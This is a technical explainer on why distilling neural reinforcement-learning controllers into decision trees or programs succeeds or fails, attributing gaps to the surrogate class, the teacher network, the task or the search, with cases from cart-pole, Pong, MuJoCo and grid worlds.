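# Why distilling neural controllers into trees and programs fails: the surrogate class, the teacher network or the task

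## What distillation is, and why it can fail

Policy distillation means training a small, readable controller, such as a decision tree or a short program, to reproduce the decisions of a neural network that already controls a system well. The purpose is usually verification. Engineers want to prove, for example, that a controller never lets a walking robot fall, and proof tools handle a tree of a few hundred branches far better than a network of many thousands of weights. The copy often performs as well as the network on simple tasks, but on harder ones it tends to be very large or noticeably worse, and the reason is seldom obvious.

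### Policies and returns

Researchers usually describe a control problem as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward at each step. In cart-pole, the standard small example, a cart runs on a straight track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller receives a reward of one for each step the pole stays up.

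A policy is a rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. "Push right whenever the pole leans right" is a policy, and so is a network with ten thousand weights. The return of a policy π is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. $J^*$ stands for the best return that any policy can reach. (Some papers use $J$ for a cost, in which case lower is better and the signs flip.)

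### Why a tree is easier to verify

A decision tree chooses an action by making a series of comparisons. A tree that balances a pole on a cart might check whether the pole's angle is above some threshold and, if so, whether its angular velocity is below another, until it reaches a leaf that holds an action. The tree therefore divides the state space into boxes with one action in each. If the physics is linear, or close to it, the statement "the pole can fall within ten steps" can be written as linear inequalities joined by *and* and *or*, and an off-the-shelf solver can look for a solution. If there is none, the pole cannot fall within ten steps. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses this method on a cart-pole tree with a single comparison. The solver took 1.5 seconds, though the proof covers only ten time steps and a linear approximation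 of the physics.

Common networks are piecewise linear too, but each hidden unit can be on or off, so the number of on-off patterns doubles with every unit. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, timed the verification of small networks and found that the time grew exponentially, as theory predicts. Bastani and colleagues also compared trees with networks on the Atari game Pong, by computing how far a game state could shift before the controller's action changed. This took under 3 seconds per state for their tree. For a network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and reached the one-hour limit on the fifth. Kohler and colleagues object that such comparisons use different software for trees and networks, which is a fair complaint about the exact ratio. Larger trees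 also take longer to verify, and one with 7,967 nodes needed 36 to 40 seconds per state on the same game. A short program is also easier to verify than a network, as long as it has few branches and simple arithmetic.

### Copying the teacher

The network to copy is the teacher, and the tree or program fitted to it is the student. The basic recipe is ordinary supervised learning, meaning that one fits a function to labelled examples. Run the teacher, record every state it meets together with the action it takes there, and fit a tree that predicts the action from the state. A recent example with several communicating agents is *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026). Its data are 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes, with 50 numbers describing each state, and its stated goal for each agent is the tree with the fewest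 mismatches:

$$\hat{\pi}=\arg\min_{T}\sum_{(s,a)}\mathbf{1}[T(s)\neq a]$$

This formula does not include reward. Each agent's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes with a depth limit of 15 and about 4,200 with a limit of 20, whereas the cart-pole tree had one.

A student fitted only to the teacher's own runs can also drift, after a mistake, into states that the teacher never visited and for which it has no labels. The common remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the student, labels each state it reaches with the action the teacher would take there, adds these examples to the data, refits the student and repeats the process.

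Kohler and colleagues fitted roughly 40,000 students in this general way, including linear rules, trees and very small networks. They scored each by normalised return, where 0 is random play and 1 is the teacher's performance. On classic control tasks like cart-pole, the students almost always matched the teacher. On the simulated robots of the MuJoCo benchmark and on Atari games, they fell short on average, even with the best copying method. That average pools students of every type and size, so it doesn't show why they did worse on these harder tasks.

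Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, use the term *distillation gap* for the return lost between teacher and student. They picture distillation as a projection. The teacher is a point in a large space of policies, the short programs form a small subset of that space, and distilling means looking for the program nearest to the teacher. That program may not have the highest return. Direct search drops the teacher and chooses a program by the return it earns, but Verma and colleagues point to earlier work in which this often missed basic performance targets. Imitation supplies a correct answer at every step, while direct search has to rely on the outcomes of whole runs.

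### What might be at fault

If a distilled tree performs badly on some task unless it is enormous, one possible reason is that the surrogate class, the set of trees, formulas or programs from which the student comes, was the wrong choice. For example, the cart-pole rule "push right if the angle plus half the angular velocity is above zero" fits on one line as a formula. On a chart of angle against angular velocity, its boundary is a sloping line. A tree that tests one variable at a time can only approximate that line with a staircase, and every step needs another node. If good control required that slope, trees would have a *representational limit*, meaning that good policies are short in some language but long in the chosen surrogate class.

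Cart-pole does not need it. The one-comparison tree of Bastani and colleagues keeps the pole up for the full 200 steps. But a network trained to balance a pole may well settle on a sloping boundary, or on something much more crooked, since nothing in ordinary training rewards it for being simple. A student that must match such a teacher everywhere spends its nodes on the staircase while a tiny tree with the same return sits unused in the same class. This is a *teacher effect*: the class contains a good small policy, but copying this teacher leads away from it. (Bastani and colleagues got their tiny tree by distillation, so no harm came of it in that instance.)

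The third explanation is that the task itself makes distillation fail. A task has *intrinsic complexity* if every near-optimal policy for it is long in every reasonable language, given the computing time allowed. For example, a cart-pole track might have a thousand potholes at irregular positions, each needing its own correction, and no sensor that detects them. Any good controller would have to store those positions somehow, whatever the language or teacher.

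In a *search failure*, a good small policy exists but the algorithm does not find it. The standard tree-fitting method, CART, is greedy: it picks the best single split, then the best split within each half, and never revisits earlier choices. It is therefore not guaranteed to find the "arg min" in the formula above. A poor result alone does not show whether the class contains no good small tree or the algorithm missed one.

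### An identity that separates them

Let $C$ be the policies in the surrogate class whose size is at most $n$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
J^*-J(\text{found}) ={}& \big[J^*-J(\text{best in }C)\big]\\
&+\big[J(\text{best in }C)-J(\text{best imitator in }C)\big]\\
&+\big[J(\text{best imitator in }C)-J(\text{found})\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

"Best in $C$" is the member of $C$ with the highest return. "Best imitator" is the member that agrees most with the teacher on the researchers' chosen measure. "Found" is what the algorithm produced. The middle terms cancel, so the identity holds for every task and algorithm. It is useful because different interventions change different brackets.

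The first bracket is the loss from requiring a policy of this class and size. It depends on the task, the class and $n$, but not on the teacher, and it can never be negative. Both a representational limit and intrinsic complexity make it large, and studying only one class cannot distinguish them. A large first bracket for trees indicates intrinsic complexity only if it stays large for formulas, programs with loops, and any other class one can think of. Comparing classes matters because Kohler and colleagues found that the class with the best trade-off between simplicity and return changed from task to task. It was a small network for LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, and a tree for Pong.

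The second bracket is the return lost by choosing a policy from $C$ by agreement instead of by return. It cannot be negative either, since the best policy in $C$ is by definition at least as good as the best imitator. A teacher effect shows up in this bracket, but the bracket also depends on how one scores agreement, so a better scoring rule can shrink it while the teacher stays the same.

The third bracket is the contribution of the search. It can be positive or negative because the algorithm optimizes agreement with the teacher, while the bracket measures return. An algorithm that fails to find the best imitator may find a policy that matches the teacher less closely but earns a higher return.

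A toy problem from Bastani and colleagues illustrates this, although they built it for a different purpose. The states form a corridor, and the controller starts in the middle. Near the left end, a step down leads to a reward of $T$. The far right end gives a slightly smaller reward, $T-\alpha$, and the far left end gives none. The class contains two policies, "always left" and "always right". With $T=30$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the teacher walks left, steps down and collects 30. "Always left" agrees with the teacher at every state on its path except the one with the step down, which it walks past, so it collects 0. "Always right" disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but collects 29.5.

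If imitation is scored by counting mismatches, the best imitator is "always left". The first bracket is then 0.5 and the second is 29.5. An algorithm that finds this imitator has a third bracket of zero and a total loss of 30. An algorithm that fails to find it and returns "always right" has a third bracket of −29.5 and a total loss of 0.5.

The teacher in this example is optimal, so a teacher effect does not require a bad teacher. Bastani and colleagues conclude that each mismatch should be weighted by how much it reduces the return, which is the idea behind their algorithm VIPER. With this weighting, "always right" becomes the best imitator and the second bracket drops to zero.

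Direct search has no imitator, so the last two brackets merge into $J(\text{best in }C)-J(\text{found})$. This difference is never negative and measures only search failure.

In practice, researchers can measure $J(\text{found})$ by running the policy, and they usually have to substitute the best known return for $J^*$. Finding the return of the best policy in $C$ exactly requires a search through all of $C$, but any policy in $C$ gives a lower bound on it, however that policy was found. If a tree with 15 nodes earns a return within 1% of $J^*$, then the first bracket for 15-node trees is at most that 1%, and the class can't explain a larger loss.

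### How many bits a good policy needs

"Every near-optimal policy is long" needs a definition of length. Fix a language $L$, a limit $\tau$ on the computing steps per action, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The near-optimal description length is

$$D_{L,\tau}(\varepsilon)=\min\{\,|p| : p\in L,\ p\text{ picks each action within }\tau\text{ steps},\ J(p)\ge J^*-\varepsilon\,\}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, defines the difficulty of a task in nearly this way, as the length of the shortest policy whose expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least $1-\varepsilon$. He also gives a version that adds the binary logarithm of the computing steps to the length. Some charge or cap for computing is necessary because, as *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) points out, a very short policy can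 take an enormous number of steps.

A claim that a task needs a certain number of bits is meaningless without a stated tolerance. One of Hernández-Orallo's tasks, borrowed from experiments with dolphins and sea lions, is to pick whichever of two panels has fewer dots. The dots vary in size, so darkness is an unreliable guide. Yet a policy that samples 100 random points on each panel and picks the lighter one, without counting any dots, scores 0.8675. That is acceptable with a tolerance of 0.2 but not with a tolerance of 0.1.

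Pereyda and Holder (2021), in *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, likewise tie a task's complexity to the smallest policy that reaches a given score. They estimate it by training networks of many sizes and looking at how score varies with size. By this measure, cart-pole was the simplest of their five tasks; the other four were image datasets. To make cart-pole comparable to the image datasets, however, they had a trained agent label its states with actions and trained the networks on those labels. The cart-pole estimate therefore reflects how hard that agent is to copy, which a teacher effect can inflate.

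One example is enough to establish an upper bound on $D$. If a 400-bit program respects the time limit and earns a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best, $D$ is at most 400, however the program was found. A lower bound is a claim about every shorter program, including those nobody has thought of, so establishing one takes either a theorem or an exhaustive search. Exhaustive search soon becomes infeasible. Searching the roughly one billion bit strings shorter than 30 bits is feasible if each is quick to test, but there are more strings shorter than 300 bits than atoms in the observable universe. Even a hundred failed distillations therefore do not establish a lower bound on $D$.

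### Does the language matter?

The choice between general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest program for a task by at most a constant. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) proves this using a compiler for language B written in language A. The compiler followed by any program in B works as a program in A, so the shortest program in A is longer than the shortest in B by at most the length of the compiler, whatever the task. The same argument applies with A and B swapped. If a policy has a time limit, the limit has to be extended to allow for translated programs, which may run more slowly.

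The invariance theorem is less useful for short policies. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large, which matters most for short strings, and *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* makes the same point about small data samples. Many controllers are short in this sense. If a policy takes 400 bits in one language and the compiler takes 40,000, the theorem allows the policy to be about a hundred times longer in another language. Anyone comparing lengths at this scale therefore has to use one language throughout.

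For restricted classes such as trees, the argument holds in only one direction. Nobody can write a compiler as a decision tree, because trees have no loops or arithmetic. In the staircase example, the formula for the sloping boundary stays the same length while the tree needs more nodes for each closer fit, so no constant bounds the difference in size. But a Python program can store any tree along with the few lines of code that walk through it, so a small good tree proves that a short good program exists. A short good program may also exist when no small good tree does.

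No algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every possible output. If one could, a fairly short program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest program is longer than a billion bits. That program would itself be a description of the string, well under a billion bits long, which is a contradiction. Trying all shorter programs does not solve the problem, because some never halt and there is no general way to tell which. A time limit removes this obstacle by stopping every candidate at step $\tau$. If each candidate's return can also be computed, $D_{L,\tau}(\varepsilon)$ is computable in principle, but the amount of computation doubles with every extra bit of program length.

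### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations imply different results when researchers change one factor and hold the others fixed, including the limit on the student's size.

| If the cause is… | Change the class | Change or remove the teacher | Strengthen the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational limit | A small good policy turns up in some other class | No help | No help |
| Teacher effect | Helps only if the new class happens to suit this teacher | A small good policy turns up in the same class | No help; the result is a more faithful copy |
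| Search failure | Helps if the new class is easier to search | Helps if the new target is easier to fit | A small good policy turns up in the same class |
| Intrinsic complexity | No help | No help | No help |

Real experiments are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Removing the teacher also removes the step-by-step labels, which makes the search harder. If direct search still finds a good small tree, the class was adequate and the fault lay with the teacher or with the way the student copied it. If it finds nothing, the teacher may still have been the problem, because the search could have missed a good tree. The row for intrinsic complexity consists entirely of failures, and an untried class or a better algorithm could overturn any of them.

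## Cart-pole, Pong and MuJoCo: where distilled trees match the network

Distilled trees match their teachers on a fair number of tasks. The best-known early examples come from VIPER, an algorithm Bastani and colleagues published in 2018. Its trees equalled the network on cart-pole and Pong and came close on a simulated running robot. It is less clear how much of each tree's size the task required and how much came from the teacher or the fitting method.

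### How VIPER works

VIPER builds on DAgger but changes how much each mistake counts, using the teacher's action values as well as its action in each state. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that follows if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the teacher makes every later decision. $V(s)$ is the total if the teacher makes the first decision too. Some networks already compute $Q$. For networks that output only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the log probability instead.

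Each round begins as in DAgger, with the teacher labelling the states that the current student reaches. (In the first round there is no student yet, so the teacher plays.) VIPER then takes two further steps:

1. Give each state the weight $w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$, which is the reward that the worst possible action would cost.
2. Draw a sample of all the examples so far, in proportion to their weights, and fit a new tree to it with CART.

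After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games each.

Suppose the teacher's estimated future reward is 150 points in each of two cart-pole states. In one, the pole is nearly upright and a wrong push would lower the total to 148, so the weight is 2. In the other, the pole is about to fall and a wrong push would lower the total to 5, so the weight is 145. The second state is about 70 times as likely to enter the sample, so CART will favor splits that give the correct action there.

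The justification is an exact formula for the distillation gap over a run of $T$ steps:

$$J(\text{teacher})-J(\text{student})=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\text{student}}\big[V_t(s_t)-Q_t(s_t,\text{student}(s_t))\big]$$

The average is over the states the student reaches, so VIPER runs the student. Each term is the expected return lost by taking the student's action in one state, according to the teacher's values.

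VIPER minimizes only an approximation to this sum, because it penalizes every mismatch as if the student had chosen the worst action. In Pong the paddle can move up, move down or stay. Suppose the teacher moves up in a state where staying would be harmless but moving down would lose the point. A tree that stays gets the full penalty for moving down, so VIPER may use nodes to copy a preference that doesn't affect the score. VIPER also gives no credit when the student's action is better than the teacher's. The weighting therefore reduces the teacher effect without removing it. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on the lost return for students whose fitting problem is convex, but fitting a tree is not convex, so the proof does not cover VIPER's trees.

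### The trees of 2018

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Return of tree and network | What the authors verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 and 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps, with linearized physics |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 and 250 | The paddle never misses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 and 21 | How far five game states can shift before the action changes |
| Half-cheetah (running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 and 4,189 | Nothing |

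On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues also tried fitted Q iteration, an older method that learns a tree from rewards without a teacher to copy. After 200,000 runs, its tree scored 104.3 out of 200. A three-node tree scores the full 200, so trees were adequate for the task and the search failed to find a good one. Copying a teacher made a good tree easier to find.

They also asked whether the controller was stable, meaning that the cart and pole settle back to rest after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor its tree was, because the reward only requires the pole to stay above a certain height. So they replaced the network with a teacher from classical control theory and let each leaf hold a linear formula instead of a fixed action. Like the first tree, the new one had three nodes and earned 200. Using a polynomial approximation of the physics, they proved it stable when all four state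 variables start within 0.03 of zero.

Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall, and the state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The 31-node tree played perfectly in simulation, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The network did not have this flaw, although Bastani and colleagues could not check the network for others. They could fix the tree's flaw either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region or by making the paddle one unit longer. With either fix, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses, provided the ball keeps a minimum vertical speed.

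In Atari Pong, the teacher played from images, while the tree received the ball's position and velocity and the motion of its own paddle. Scores run from −21 to 21. VIPER needed 31 nodes to tie the opponent (a score of 0), 127 to score 20, and 769 to score 21. The last point, about 2% of the range, required a tree six times larger, so the size needed to match the network depends heavily on how small a score gap counts as a match. Plain DAgger needed 127, 3,459 and 7,967 nodes for the same three scores.

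All these sizes are upper bounds, and on small grid worlds exact search finds better trees than VIPER. The half-cheetah tree was also handicapped because the robot's motors take continuous forces, and a tree with a fixed force at each leaf can imitate a smooth change only in steps. That would be a representational limit, but one tree of 9,757 nodes is not enough to establish it.

### Trees that can subtract

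Distilled trees did much better on Atari after a small change to the surrogate class, which let each node test the difference between two inputs as well as a single input. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduced INTERPRETER, a method that fits such trees. The inputs are the coordinates of on-screen objects, which the tool OCAtari reads from the game's memory. Trees that tested only single inputs did not come close to their teachers, even with many nodes. With differences allowed, trees of 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers on six of eight games.

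This seems to conflict with VIPER's success on Pong, where each test in the tree used a single input. The likely explanation is that Bastani and colleagues supplied the ball's velocity as an input. OCAtari supplies positions, and velocity is the difference between an object's present and previous positions. A tree that cannot subtract needs many separate tests of the two positions to capture that difference. Subtraction also gives the distance between two objects, such as a paddle and a ball. The trees were limited in what they could represent, but adding the right inputs would have removed that limit just as well as changing the trees. A claim that a compact tree cannot play some game is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

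Kohler and colleagues also compared VIPER's weighting with plain DAgger on Atari Pong. For a given number of nodes, the two methods performed about equally well on average, which contradicts the tenfold advantage reported in 2018. They suggest three possible reasons: their action values may have been inaccurate, difference tests may make the weighting less useful, or the result may depend on their having limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. If the third reason is correct, part of the advantage reported in 2018 came from how Bastani and colleagues controlled tree size.

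Games with many objects also caused a memory problem. Testing every pair of inputs multiplies the number of candidate splits, and the fitting program ran out of memory on Kangaroo, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The authors recorded these runs as random play. In a table of results, such a run would look like proof that trees cannot play the game, although the search never produced a tree. Many inputs, such as the positions of ladders, never change during play. Removing them cut Seaquest from 172 inputs to 54, and scores on the Atari games improved substantially.

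In the INTERPRETER experiments on classic control tasks, trees copied from networks trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, consistently outperformed those networks. Trees copied from networks trained with DQN, another common algorithm, did poorly when the network's own training had failed to converge. The tree class and the tasks were the same, so the teacher made the difference. But a tree copied from a network that performs badly would be expected to perform badly too. The comparison does not isolate the more interesting case of a teacher that performs well in a needlessly complicated way.

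INTERPRETER matched its teachers on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. It failed on two others, Walker2d and Hopper, and on the Atari game Tennis. It still failed on Walker2d and Tennis with 64 nodes.

### Forty thousand students

In the largest comparison so far, a 2025 survey, Kohler and colleagues distilled roughly 40,000 students from teacher networks in a public collection. They distilled 15 kinds of student from each teacher: a linear rule, five sizes of ordinary tree (4 to 128 nodes), five sizes of tree that can combine inputs in a test, and four sizes of small neural network. Some students learned only from the teacher's own runs, and others learned by plain DAgger or by DAgger with VIPER's weighting.

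| Group | Tasks | Inputs per state | How the teachers learned | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 8, including cart-pole and LunarLander | 2 to 24 | PPO or DQN | about 35,000 |
| MuJoCo robots | Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d | 8 to 17 | SAC | about 5,000 |
| Object-based Atari | Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest | 20 to 452 | DQN | about 400 |

SAC is a learning algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces. Nearly nine tenths of the students are in the easiest group, so the headline number is weak evidence about the harder tasks.

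Small networks tended to come closest to the teacher on classic control, and trees tended to on the Atari games. Kohler and colleagues considered a task solved if a student reached a fixed score, such as 14 points on Pong or 3,000 on HalfCheetah. At least one small student solved each of those two. VIPER's half-cheetah tree, with 9,757 nodes, looks excessive by comparison, although VIPER had a different teacher and scored above 3,000. Kohler and colleagues do not say how many tasks every class failed. The only one they name is Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs, where no student reached the required 2,000 points.

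On Pong, only the simpler students solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that limiting complexity acts as regularization, stopping a student from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Within a single class of trees, raising the size limit only adds candidates, so the best achievable return cannot fall. If larger students in a class do worse, the cause must be how they copy the network or how they are fitted to the data.

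The survey's results cannot show whether the surrogate class or the teacher is responsible for a failure, because every student was trained to copy a teacher network. If all the trees failed on Walker2d, there might be no good small tree for the task, or the SAC network might use a strategy that small trees cannot reproduce while another strategy would suit them. A failure of linear students would be just as ambiguous, since Kohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which random search on reward, without a teacher, found linear policies that solved MuJoCo tasks.

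The teachers also changed with the task, with SAC used for all the robots and DQN for all the Atari games. VIPER's weighting could not be used for the robots because it requires discrete actions, and a robot's motor forces vary continuously. Only classic control had two kinds of teacher, and there the students almost always matched their teachers. Measuring the teacher's effect would require distilling several equally good teachers for the same hard task into the same surrogate class and comparing the sizes of the students.

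Kohler and colleagues looked for features of a task that predict how simple its good students are. The number of inputs was the best predictor, accounting for 81% of the predictive importance for computing time per action and 36% for program size. This is weak evidence of intrinsic complexity, because the analysis covers only 16 tasks and the number of inputs depends partly on how the game is encoded. Most of a game's inputs may be constants, as INTERPRETER showed on Seaquest.

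The Seaquest results also depend on how "match" is defined. In the 2024 experiments, which compared each tree with its PPO teacher, INTERPRETER trees reached scores at least comparable to the teacher's. In the 2025 survey, which used a fixed threshold, no student solved the game. A perfect copy of a weak teacher would pass the first test and fail the second, and PPO teachers can be weak on Seaquest. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports an object-based PPO agent that averaged about 1,055 points, roughly half the threshold.

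### Pong players that follow the wrong paddle

Delfosse and colleagues mainly study how trained players make their decisions. Their players receive a list of objects, the objects' positions, and relations between objects, such as distances and velocities. A small network learns to play from these inputs, and VIPER then distils it into a tree that people can read.

One Pong tree chose its moves mainly by the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a slight delay, so a player that stays level with the opponent is usually level with the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 99.6%.

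To check this reading, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. Both the object-based players and networks that play from images fell to the level of random play. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model (2025)* describes the same failure in an image-based player with the maximum Pong score. An importance map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's decision, had suggested that this player was tracking the ball sensibly.

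Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the inputs and trained again. The new players averaged 17.5 points, against 17.2 for those that could see the opponent, and they also played well when it was invisible. They won by returning the ball at steep angles that the opponent has trouble reaching. The experiment also removed a few other inputs and some redundant actions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the opponent. But it does show that a good Pong policy doesn't need the opponent's position, even though the original players relied on it.

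Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar habits in other games. They altered Atari games by overwriting values in memory, mostly to make the games easier, and tested agents trained on the originals. In the altered Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Object-based agents coped well with changes of colour but lost much of their score under most changes to the gameplay. Those that used distilled trees lost less than 30% on 9 of 15 games. The trees' inputs also included precomputed relations such as distances, so the tree form may not be why they did better. About 130 people practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes and then tried the altered ones. On average they improved on 13 of the 15.

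Trained networks do not always learn the Pong shortcut. Blüml and colleagues tested six image-based networks on the altered game, and five dropped to −13 points or lower. The sixth, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, dropped only from 9 points to 6. But it played the original game worse than most of the others, so it doesn't show that a network can play equally well without the shortcut.

### Does a needless habit make the tree larger?

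A drop in score on an altered game does not mean that the policy was needlessly complicated for the original. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, and trained agents tend to stay there and punch. One altered version removes the dangerous monkeys. An agent that relies on them for points will score badly in that version, even though its policy suited the original rewards. Near-optimal description length counts only the return on the original task. A policy that also handles altered versions may need to be longer, because it has more situations to deal with.

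The Pong teacher's habit of moving towards the opponent's height is better evidence of needless structure, since retraining without the opponent gave the same return on the original game. But the habit may well have made the tree smaller, because it takes one or two tests on a difference that the player already has as an input. A policy based on the ball may also need to account for the ball's speed and direction, especially if it aims for steep shots. In that case, correcting the teacher would enlarge the tree.

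The opposite could have happened in VIPER's Atari Pong experiment. The teacher there was a DQN network that took the whole screen as input, and Delfosse and colleagues found that DQN players also fail when the opponent disappears. VIPER's tree did not have the opponent's paddle among its inputs. If the teacher followed the opponent's paddle, the tree had to reproduce the teacher's choices from the ball's position, which is close to the paddle's but not identical. Whenever the opponent lagged behind the ball, the teacher's labels would have been effectively noise for CART, which may have used some of the tree's 769 nodes to fit it. This is a guess, but one could test it by training two Pong teachers to the same score, one with the opponent visible and one without, distilling both into trees with the same ball and paddle inputs, and counting the nodes each tree needs to score 21.

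## Grid worlds whose best small tree is known

Nobody knows the size of the smallest tree that plays Pong perfectly, so it is hard to tell whether VIPER's 769-node tree is larger than necessary. On problems with a few hundred states, however, a solver can find the best tree of a given depth and prove that no other tree of that depth gets a higher return. The difference in return between that tree and a distilled tree of the same depth measures how much imitation loses for reasons other than the surrogate class.

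### Finding the best tree with a solver

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, wrote the search for the best tree as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method, OMDT, starts from a standard way of solving a decision process without any tree. Let $x_{s,a}$ be the number of times the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$, on average and with later visits discounted. The return is then a weighted sum of these counts:

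$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,r_{s,a}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x_{s,a}=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s\mid s',a)\,x_{s',a}\ \text{ for every } s$$

Here $r_{s,a}$ is the expected reward, $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s\mid s',a)$ is the probability of moving from $s'$ to $s$ after action $a$. The constraint requires the controller to leave each state as often as it starts there or arrives there. Every set of counts that satisfies it corresponds to a policy.

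OMDT adds yes-or-no variables that describe a tree of fixed depth. The solver chooses exactly one test for each internal node, such as "column is at most 4", and exactly one action for each leaf. Further constraints determine which leaf each state reaches and set $x_{s,a}$ to zero for every action other than that leaf's. The solver therefore maximizes the return directly, without a teacher.

As it runs, the solver keeps the best tree found so far and an upper bound on the return of any tree of that depth. Vos and Verwer count a tree as optimal once its return and the bound are within 0.01% of each other. The running time can grow exponentially with the size of the optimization problem. OMDT also requires every transition probability, so a simulator is not enough.

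Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 problems, using trees of depth three (at most seven tests and eight leaves) and a two-hour time limit. VIPER's teacher was the exact optimal policy rather than a network. They computed this policy by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of its successors until the values converge. The table shows normalised returns averaged over three runs, where 0 is the return from uniformly random play and 1 is the exact optimum.

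| Problem | States | Actions | VIPER | OMDT | Did the solver prove its tree optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| FrozenLake 4×4 | 16 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 | Yes |
| FrozenLake 8×8 | 64 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.95 | Yes |
| FrozenLake 12×12 | 144 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.68 | No |
| Inventory management | 101 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
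| System administrator, network 1 | 256 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.92 | No |
| System administrator, network 2 | 256 | 9 | 0.59 | 0.58 | No |
| System administrator, tree network | 128 | 8 | 0.57 | 0.70 | No |
| Tic-tac-toe against random play | 2,424 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.43 | No |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | 5 | −0.10 | 0.52 | No |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | Yes |
| XOR | 200 | 2 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Yes |

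OMDT's trees score at least 0.92 on eight of the problems, so eight leaves are often nearly enough. VIPER does worse than OMDT on eight problems, equally well on three and better on two. In 3D navigation, where a robot crosses a 5×5×5 block of cells that may each destroy it, both methods match the optimum with trees of seven tests. An exact copy of the optimal policy, made with the tool dtControl, has 68 tests.

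### Leaves for places the controller never reaches

In FrozenLake, a player crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. A move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and sideways otherwise. On the 12×12 grid, VIPER scored 0.19 and OMDT 0.68. OMDT's solver ran out of time, so a better depth-3 tree may exist.

Vos and Verwer plotted the paths of both controllers over 10,000 runs. The optimal policy often goes through the right side of the grid, and VIPER's tree has leaves for the actions there. But a controller following this tree never reaches that side. It stays on the left, where the tree has too few leaves to steer it around the holes. OMDT's tree uses its leaves for the part of the grid its controller crosses.

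This happens even though VIPER also trains on the states that the student reaches. There are two possible explanations, which Vos and Verwer did not test separately. The data still include the teacher's runs from the first round, and the weights assume that the teacher takes over after each action. Heading right may be an excellent start if an optimal player makes the remaining moves, but a poor one if a tree with eight leaves has to make them.

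The scores at other depths help to separate the causes. Each cell gives OMDT's score and then VIPER's:

| Depth limit | FrozenLake 4×4 | FrozenLake 12×12 | XOR | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19, 0.04 | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.15, 0.05 | −0.06, −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.34, 0.30 | 1.00, 0.13 | 0.61, 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.96, 0.67 | 0.68, 0.19 | 1.00, 0.34 | 0.43, 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.19 | 1.00, 0.90 | 0.68, 0.83 |

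On the 12×12 grid, VIPER's score drops from 0.30 to 0.19 when the depth limit rises from two to three. Every tree allowed under the lower limit is also allowed under the higher one, so the surrogate class does not cause the drop.

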